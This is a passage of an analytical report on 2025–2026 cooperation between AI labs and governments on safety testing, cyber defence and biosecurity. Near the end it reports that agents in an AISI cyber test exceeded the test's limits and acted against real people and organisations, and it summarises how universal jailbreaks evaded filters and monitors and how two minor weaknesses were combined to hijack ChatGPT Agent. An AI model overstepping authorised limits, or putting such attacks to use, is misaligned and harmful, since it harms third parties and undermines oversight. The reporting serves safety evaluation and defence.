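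OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, told WIRED that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. She called Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access disappointing because OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said the company would keep giving OpenAI access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to the WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*.

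The testing had finished several weeks before the revocation, although TechBriefly (2025) presents the revocation as the reason the collaboration was short-lived. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the revocation was unrelated to the collaboration. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the exercise, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude.

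Nulty's promise is hard to apply because a company testing how safely Claude handles dangerous requests may send the same prompts through the same API as a company trying to build a better product than Claude. OpenAI's internal comparisons seem to have served both purposes. The company whose model is being tested judges the purpose for itself, so a lab that relies on ordinary commercial access can lose it over a dispute unrelated to safety.

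### Attempts to repeat the exercise

The models tested in the exercise are long out of date. In its 2026 test, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models it attacked, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to how the companies' current models behave.

Zaremba wanted the practice to spread and thought this kind of collaboration was becoming more important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). There is no public sign that Google, Meta or any other lab has joined a similar exchange, or that OpenAI and Anthropic have completed a second one.

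On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported talks on a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

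Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describe negotiations still under way. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the deal after it reached the contracts stage. The word "neared" in the original headline fits Ehsan's version better, but he was writing for an investment site about another outlet's reporting, so it remains unclear which account is correct.

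Even under a signed agreement on those terms, Anthropic could not have tested Astra in the weeks before its release, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical and a second opinion would have been most useful.

Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises like this one to be a small part of its safety work, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They considered it more practical to publish tests for anyone to use. According to its *Alignment Science Blog*, Anthropic has since released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. A lab can use such a tool to run a competitor's tests without negotiating with the competitor, but it also decides for itself whether to publish the results.

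ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see source code, training data and unreleased models. That is far more than Anthropic saw in 2025, and more than a company would willingly show a competitor. However, the first projects mainly examine whether models work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice, so they do not replace a rival's tests of biological or cyber misuse. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about how mature the science of such testing is and how independent the evaluators are.

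## Joint work on cyber defence

When a tester finds that a model can break into a computer system, the system's users are no safer until someone repairs the flaw the model used. Several labs therefore give defenders, such as software companies and security teams, early or special access to capable models so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have models that can exploit them. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that this is one of the most effective responses to attacks that use AI.

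Finding a software flaw first protects users only if the repair reaches them before an attacker discovers the same flaw.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

A person or a model finds a possible flaw. Someone then has to reproduce it, rate how serious it is and check that nobody has already fixed it. If the flaw is real, the finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the maintainers are often volunteers. The maintainers write a repair, called a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the patch.

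By convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch is released, whichever comes first. Attackers can still learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so people who are slow to install it may be in more danger than before.

AI has sped up the first step far more than the others. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures for each stage of a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. In the table below, "serious" flaws are those that someone, or the model itself, rated high or critical.

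| Stage | Flaws by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Of these, flaws that proved to be real | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that people also rated as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

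People had assessed only 28% of the flaws that the model rated as serious, so checking was the first big delay. The second was patching the flaws after they were reported. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already patched, which would leave out the slowest cases. Many of the reports were also less than 90 days old.

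Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Anthropic's model. Business customers that scanned their own software with Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The table covers work only up to the patch. A hospital or water company that runs the software still has to test and install the update, often with few technical staff. Meserole expects these organisations to be hit especially hard, because automation could make them worthwhile targets when previously they weren't worth a skilled attacker's time.

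### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Competitors built systems that could find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provided technical support and each donated $350,000 in model credits to the seven finalists. Microsoft gave cloud computing credits for the semifinal and supplied experts.

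Cooperating this way was easy for the labs because they only had to supply their products to a neutral organiser and did not have to reveal anything to each other. The teams could also combine rival models. Theori, which came third, mainly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, which took place in August 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models, and could not touch its system once the final began. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, including the data transfer tool curl. Most were new versions of historical flaws, written so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

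Some tasks required a system to search a whole program, and others only a recent change to it. A team earned up to two points for an input that proved a flaw existed, for instance by crashing the program, and up to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Teams earned less for late answers and lost points if too many of their answers were wrong.

In the final, the teams' seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws in the final, so some early reports give lower percentages. A defender who used only one of the systems would probably find fewer flaws.

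The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially reported 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects and reported that the teams had patched 12 of them.

An older technique called fuzzing could find about half of the planted flaws, so the 86% does not measure what language models added. A fuzzer feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to see which ones make it fail. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams found 22 that it missed, mostly because language models could work out what kind of input a program expected.

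The headline figure overstates how reliable the patches were. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents proof of each planted flaw and asked them to repair it. Among the flaws for which an agent's patch passed every automatic check, human reviewers found the patch was wrong for 38% with one agent and 46% with the other. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. Among the finalists, about 84% and 79% of the top two teams' patches were correct, but two other teams got fewer than a third right. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, though the two agents' error rates do not depend on who won.

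DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the awards ceremony, shows that a task could be any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw existed or an assessment of someone else's report. The $152 is therefore not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and models, or more than $8,000 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single good system would cost less per flaw, because several teams often paid to repair the same one. Neither the $152 nor the $8,000 average includes the wages of the people who built the systems.

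DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and offered another $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology to use. Zhang and colleagues warn that the systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which a volunteer maintainer is unlikely to have. At least one of the systems, FuzzingBrain, is still in use. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, credits it with finding 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev.

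### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some of the flaws the model had already found. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

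Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the 11 outside launch partners, compete with Anthropic in AI and belong to the Forum. The other partners were Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI and Meta were not launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also received access at the start, and in June Anthropic added about 150 in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

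Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic much less than their face value, since it sets the price. They also introduce customers to a product they later have to pay for, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it writes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell partners access through their cloud services, so these rivals also have a commercial interest in the model.

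The project is joint only in a limited sense. Anthropic chooses the members, controls the model and publishes the combined results. The partners scan their own products and the open-source software they depend on, and have agreed to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able". Google and Microsoft did not have to give anyone access to their own models.

Even this limited cooperation can make a rival's product safer. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that in October Anthropic described flaws that an unreleased Claude model had found in Google, Apple and Microsoft software. Google had assigned public reference numbers to 62 flaws in its Chrome browser and patched them. All these details come from Anthropic. Software companies have good reason to accept such reports from a competitor, because ignoring them would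 leave their own customers exposed.

#### What the partners and maintainers have repaired

By October, Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. People had rated more than 33,000 of them as serious. Developers had released over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch repaired one flaw, developers had repaired about 7% of the flaws found.

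That percentage is very rough. One patch can fix several flaws, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners classified their findings differently. The partner figures come from 33 reports and run only through July. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, but the partners that answered its survey may have been those with the most to report.

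Outsiders can examine the open-source work more closely because Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counts 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in the previous two months. VulnCheck calls this a "staggering failure".

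The comparison is too harsh, because the total on Anthropic's dashboard counts every candidate flaw the model produced, before anyone checked it (Anthropic, 2026). The 217 fixes are about 4% of the 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic describes as verified. The ledger may also miss some fixes, since VulnCheck found 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. Even if maintainers had fixed all 442, the share would be only about 8%, so the basic criticism holds.

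The security expert Bruce Schneier had a different complaint about the May update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and its ledger offers a partial solution. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full record. Changing the record would change the hash, so when Anthropic later reveals the record, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the record since publishing the hash.

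The ledger prevents Anthropic from making up a discovery and backdating it, but a matching hash does not prove that a flaw was real or serious. The ledger covers only open-source software, so nobody can use it to check the 129,000 flaws attributed to the partners, which make up most of the claimed results.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cyber work, and the merged programme offers three levels of trusted access.

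Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can apply and how Anthropic tested the safeguards. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times at each level.

| Level | Who can get it | What they can do | Result in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access | Anyone | Review code and look for flaws in source code they own | Safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt |
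| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm flaws | Safeguards intervened in 46; the other 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised attacks to test a system's defences | No interventions; 34 succeeded |
| Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Also test high-risk systems such as power grids and flight systems | About the same as Red Team Access |

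Opus 5.5 succeeded in 68% of attempts with Red Team Access, the same as with no safeguards, so the safeguards would have made almost no difference on this test to an attacker who obtained that access. Real-time blocks still apply to some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise Anthropic depends on checking applicants carefully and monitoring what they do. The test didn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work, which is what most defenders would want to know.

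OpenAI has its own programmes, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. According to Meserole, Trusted Access for Cyber, much like Glasswing, aims to help trusted security workers find and repair flaws faster, respond better to incidents and protect critical infrastructure. Daybreak is a wider security project through which OpenAI has offered approved users a specialised cyber model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to use Daybreak to give more defenders access with less restrictive safeguards.

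Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public and invited particular organisations to use it, whereas OpenAI released Astra widely and held back only its most advanced cyber abilities. Since October, Anthropic's arrangement has looked more like OpenAI's, with general models for everyone and fewer restrictions for people who pass its checks.

The programmes have similar aims, but each lab runs its own. A security team that wants to use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models has to satisfy each company, and their criteria may differ. Neither the Forum's warnings nor the common scales for rating jailbreaks involve joint vetting of applicants, so an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can still apply to OpenAI. Shared checks would save honest applicants time, but a wrong decision could shut someone out of several companies' models at once.

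### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter on defending against cyberattacks that use AI. The signatories warned that such attacks would become much more common and sophisticated within months. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* says they cited recent testing incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

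They called on all organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority for their leaders, fix weaknesses and confirm that the fixes work, and give each user and program only the access it needs. They called on technology and security companies to make AI-powered defence widely available and write practical guides to using it. They also called on governments to coordinate defence at local, national and international level, share intelligence and help with funding.

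The signatories asked the most of frontier labs: responsible access to models, significant funding, training, hands-on support and better testing. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reports that this help should go especially to critical infrastructure organisations with small budgets, such as hospitals and water utilities.

The letter mentions no amounts of money for labs or governments. A signatory could give very little and still claim to have done what it asked of others. Many signatories also sell the products they recommend. That doesn't make their advice wrong, but a water company with no money for security needs someone to pay for the tools and staff who can use them.

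Some later steps fit the letter's requests. OpenAI's plans for Daybreak in September and Anthropic's new access levels in October both offered more defenders access to capable models. However, Anthropic had been adding organisations since June, so it might well have done this without the letter. Both steps mainly provide access, which costs a lab less than the hands-on support a small hospital would need.

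### Attackers can use the same abilities

Meserole told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents at every stage of a cyberattack, from choosing targets to stealing data. Less skilled criminals had used AI to write ransomware and sell it.

Supporters of early access reply that attackers will get these abilities anyway, so defenders should have them first. This argument is strong if the head start gives defenders enough time to make repairs. In April 2026 the head start was short. Glasswing began on 7 April, and by 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute had published an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved one of the institute's complex simulated networks. GPT-5.5 was not necessarily equal to Mythos Preview in every respect, but a competitor had come close in less than the 90 days that maintainers usually have to fix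 a single flaw.

OpenAI's model also had safeguards, so attackers did not automatically gain its capabilities. However, Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos. Anthropic has since released more capable models to the public with safeguards it considers adequate.

Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting it protected people less than Anthropic claimed, but defenders also had less need to wait for access. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

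Attackers have so far shown little sign of exploiting the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws, and takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Another possible explanation is that the patches arrived in time. Attackers ignore most published flaws anyway, so the low number is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

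Defenders have one lasting advantage, which is that they can scan new software and remove flaws before releasing it. Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually, but considers the period before then dangerous, because people are finding flaws quickly and patching them slowly. That period could last a long time for organisations with old equipment that nobody updates.

### Maintainers cannot keep up with the reports

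Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people. In June, VulnCheck estimated that, at its initial pace, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers the rest of its existing findings.

Anthropic first responded by paying outside security firms to check findings before reporting them. Those firms have confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, although Anthropic counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as confirmed. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the service sends maintainers unverified findings in bulk, leaving maintainers to check them.

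The early result from curl is discouraging. Its maintainers decided that 19 of 34 reports were not security flaws and that six were real but minor, and they had not yet judged the other nine. This is only one project, and people have searched its code unusually thoroughly, so it may not be typical. Still, the contrast with the 94% suggests that the outside firms were doing useful work, much of which falls to volunteers when the firms are not involved.

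The ledger marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, meaning that each matches another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck also argues that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, and cites these duplicates as evidence. The worry is reasonable, but the duplicates do not demonstrate it.

The labs could help by paying to fix software flaws as well as to find them. When it expanded Glasswing in June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting patches to users. In August it announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for a model to write patches. But the AI Cyber Challenge showed that a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, so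 a maintainer has to find time to read it. Paying maintainers for their time would address that problem more directly, and the $4 million in donations is much less than the value of the credits.

Searching more slowly would also be risky, because an attacker with a similar model would not wait for maintainers to catch up. It makes more sense to keep searching, check the findings, and report the most dangerous ones first. But a large store of unpatched flaws is itself an information hazard, and Anthropic has to protect it until maintainers fix the flaws.

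### Companies decide whom to trust

A lab that offers trusted access decides which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing began with some of the world's largest companies, which already had large security teams. Individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access, but not for Red Team Access, even though independent researchers find many important flaws. At the highest level of access, the US government helps review applicants, so a power company in another country may need US approval to test its own network with the model.

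Rivals have another reason to be uneasy, because Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data to check for misuse. A competitor that uses Claude to search for weaknesses in its own products could therefore give Anthropic a record of them. Anthropic has exempted some organisations from this requirement and plans to let eligible companies store the data on systems they control, which would reduce the problem.

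Someone has to decide who gets access, because a model that can attack a power grid should not be available to everyone who claims to be a defender. The lab can see how its model is used and can cut off access quickly. Published criteria also improve on Glasswing's original invitations, because an organisation can at least find out what it needs to qualify.

An independent body could apply the same criteria to every lab's models and hear appeals from people a lab had rejected. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually be the best place for large cyber defence projects. Six months later, Anthropic moved Glasswing into its own verification programme instead.

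## The UK AI Biosecurity Lab and the government testing institutes

Rival labs can also contribute to the same work through separate arrangements with a public body. The British government has tested companies' models in this way since 2023, through its AI Security Institute (AISI). In October 2026 it announced another organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use several companies' models to defend against disease outbreaks and biological attacks.

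### What the AI Biosecurity Lab will do

The lab will start by trying to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October. It will work with the UK's public health, animal health and defence science agencies, and with the medicines regulator.

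Early detection and vaccines limit the harm if someone gets past a model's safeguards or uses a model that has none, and they work equally well against a natural outbreak. The lab could therefore be worth its cost even if models give novices little uplift, which the trials have not settled. But neither of these first tasks involves making a model refuse dangerous requests, so OpenAI and Anthropic will not learn from them whether their filters work.

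| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and trusted access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Joint research, and possibly trusted access to Gemini and its science models |
| Basecamp Research, a British company | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

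The companies' share is in credits, not cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). As with Project Glasswing, the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value. The lab cannot use them to pay staff or buy equipment.

Suppose the lab wanted to spot new viruses by analysing sewage from airports. A model could help write the software and pick out unusual genetic sequences, and the credits would cover that. Someone would still have to collect the samples and run the sequencing machines, which takes cash. At the price Anthropic charged for text written by Claude Mythos Preview, £100 million would buy about a trillion tokens, so the lab may well run short of cash before it runs short of credits. (The government has separately promised £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK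 to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).)

Stan notes that the government named no director, site or start date for the lab, and did not say over how many years it would spend the £100 million. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, with members from universities, industry and the third sector. The Cabinet Office promised details of the committee later. Nobody can yet judge how independent the lab will be, because the Cabinet Office did not explain who will appoint its board, whether the companies will have a say in choosing projects, who will own what the lab develops, or whether it may publish results that embarrass a supplier.

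### OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme

OpenAI will provide its share through Rosalind Biodefense, a programme it launched on 29 May 2026. The programme offers trusted access to GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology and drug research that OpenAI introduced the month before.

Researchers, public health teams and companies anywhere in the world can apply to use the model to build defensive tools, and those OpenAI accepts use it for free, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. Selected agencies of the US and allied governments can also request access for approved work on public health or biodefence.

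OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduces the first users. One, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. It looks at what the DNA would do, because a screen that only compares orders with known dangerous sequences could miss a new design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether the model can help its scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is using the model to speed up vaccine development, including for a strain of Ebola that had no licensed vaccine.

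These are sensible uses, but at the launch the partners could only describe what they hoped to do. Fourth Eon, for example, was "excited to test" the model. OpenAI's launch text contains no results showing how much the model helps, and the British lab is joining a programme only five months old.

### Should the companies that raise the risk equip the defence?

OpenAI and Anthropic make models that might help someone start an outbreak, and they will now supply tools for dealing with one. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that abilities useful for developing therapies also have implications for biosecurity. A critic could fairly say that the companies are creating demand for their own products, as with the Glasswing credits, and that ministers may be slower to criticise or regulate companies they rely on.

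People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and welcomed the biosecurity lab on the company's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). There is no sign that he acted improperly, but such moves are another reason to publish rules on conflicts of interest.

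The companies reply that they have what defenders need. OpenAI argues that as models become more capable in biology, the institutions that prevent and respond to outbreaks need equally powerful tools. The government has no comparable models of its own, and buying ordinary access would not be enough, because public models may block the dual-use biology that a vaccine researcher needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that no company can sufficiently reduce such risks alone, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

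This is a convincing case for using the companies' models, since refusing them would weaken the defence without reducing the risk. The government can accept the companies' help without letting them choose the lab's projects or withhold its findings. Having several suppliers should also help, because the lab can compare models and switch between them, although its credits will give it a reason to favour two of the four companies.

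### How the government institutes test rival models

AISI tests what models can do and whether their safeguards hold, which the new lab's first tasks don't include. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

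The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. Later that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI has since added a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous abilities and safeguards. The companies take part voluntarily, and these arrangements give the institutes no power to stop a release.

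To measure ability, AISI gives different companies' models the same tasks. When AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to get all the way through one of its simulated cyberattacks, for example, readers could compare the result with those of other companies' models. OpenAI did not have to show its model to a competitor or agree with one on a test. (The labs' plan for a standards body, which the next section covers, would give industry a larger part in testing.)

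The institutes' staff test safeguards by trying to break them. They have had much more to work with than OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in their 2025 exercise. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company provided early versions of its filters, models with and without safeguards, descriptions of known weaknesses, and the scores that the filters gave each message. With those scores, a tester whose attack fails can still see whether a change brought it closer to success. The main advantage of a public tester is that a company can share all this with it without helping a competitor.

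#### A biological safeguard that OpenAI repaired

The best-documented repair took place in 2025. In May, AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those for the then-unreleased ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the process.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on what counted as biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning produced by the separate AI models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off account bans so that the testers could continue after an attack that would normally have triggered one.

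AISI's team, which included specialists in both biosecurity and attacks on AI, then looked for universal jailbreaks. When it found a weakness, OpenAI changed the safeguards and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Some of AISI's jailbreaks got past the monitors, and OpenAI used them to strengthen the monitors and test whether they had improved. AISI also found gaps in OpenAI's product setup that let harmful material in or out unchecked, and OpenAI closed them. Testing the model alone could not have found these gaps, because they lay in how the product's parts fitted together.

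Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered many warnings. An ordinary attacker making the same attempts would probably have lost their account before finding one. OpenAI reports that AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger.

OpenAI has an interest in describing the work as a success, and it did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the repairs. But AISI referred readers to OpenAI's account, and NIST wrote that the accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic described "concrete security improvements". OpenAI's account is better evidence than the Forum has offered for its members' private exchanges, because it names the products, the kinds of flaw and the kinds of repair, and the people who found the flaws supported it.

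Anthropic made a larger change after government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised a harmful conversation so that the company's filters did not recognise it. An attacker might have got around a fix for that one disguise by inventing another, so Anthropic restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness.

CAISI's work with OpenAI also led to a quick repair, this time of a security flaw rather than a misuse safeguard. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, producing an attack that could take over a user's session and worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

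#### What the testing leaves open

Repairs at one company do not automatically reach the others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions learning from the institutes about a weakness in the other's models, and the institutes presumably had to agree to keep the details secret to get access. But testers can use a technique that worked on one system as a starting point for testing the next. AISI also publishes general findings that any developer can use. In October 2026, for instance, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

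By December 2025, when it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. But some systems were much harder to break than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for some kinds of request.

Testing can create its own risks. According to OpenAI, AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the limits of a cyber test that began on 25 July. The test was supposed to stay inside simulated networks. AISI disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations, and it later published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack nobody had asked for. AISI has since tightened security, though it says some work remains. An institute that tests every leading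 model needs exceptionally secure facilities because it brings those models' dangerous abilities together in one place.

### The US limit on British access

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the company agrees, and in September 2026 the US government asked two companies to wait. An executive order in June had already proposed that the US government see certain models before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Developers would take part voluntarily.

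Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

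Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. There is no report of a legal order behind the request.

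Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior US official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The security reason has some force because it resembles the argument for Project Glasswing that defenders should have time to fix their systems before more people get the model. AISI's accident in July could have added to the security worries, although the official did not cite it.

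The delay also means that tests may find weaknesses only after the public has been exposed to them, when safeguards are much harder to change. The American institute could do the same tests, but it would lose a partner whose work NIST had praised a year earlier. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already argued in July that holding back models just before release does not slow the development of more capable ones.

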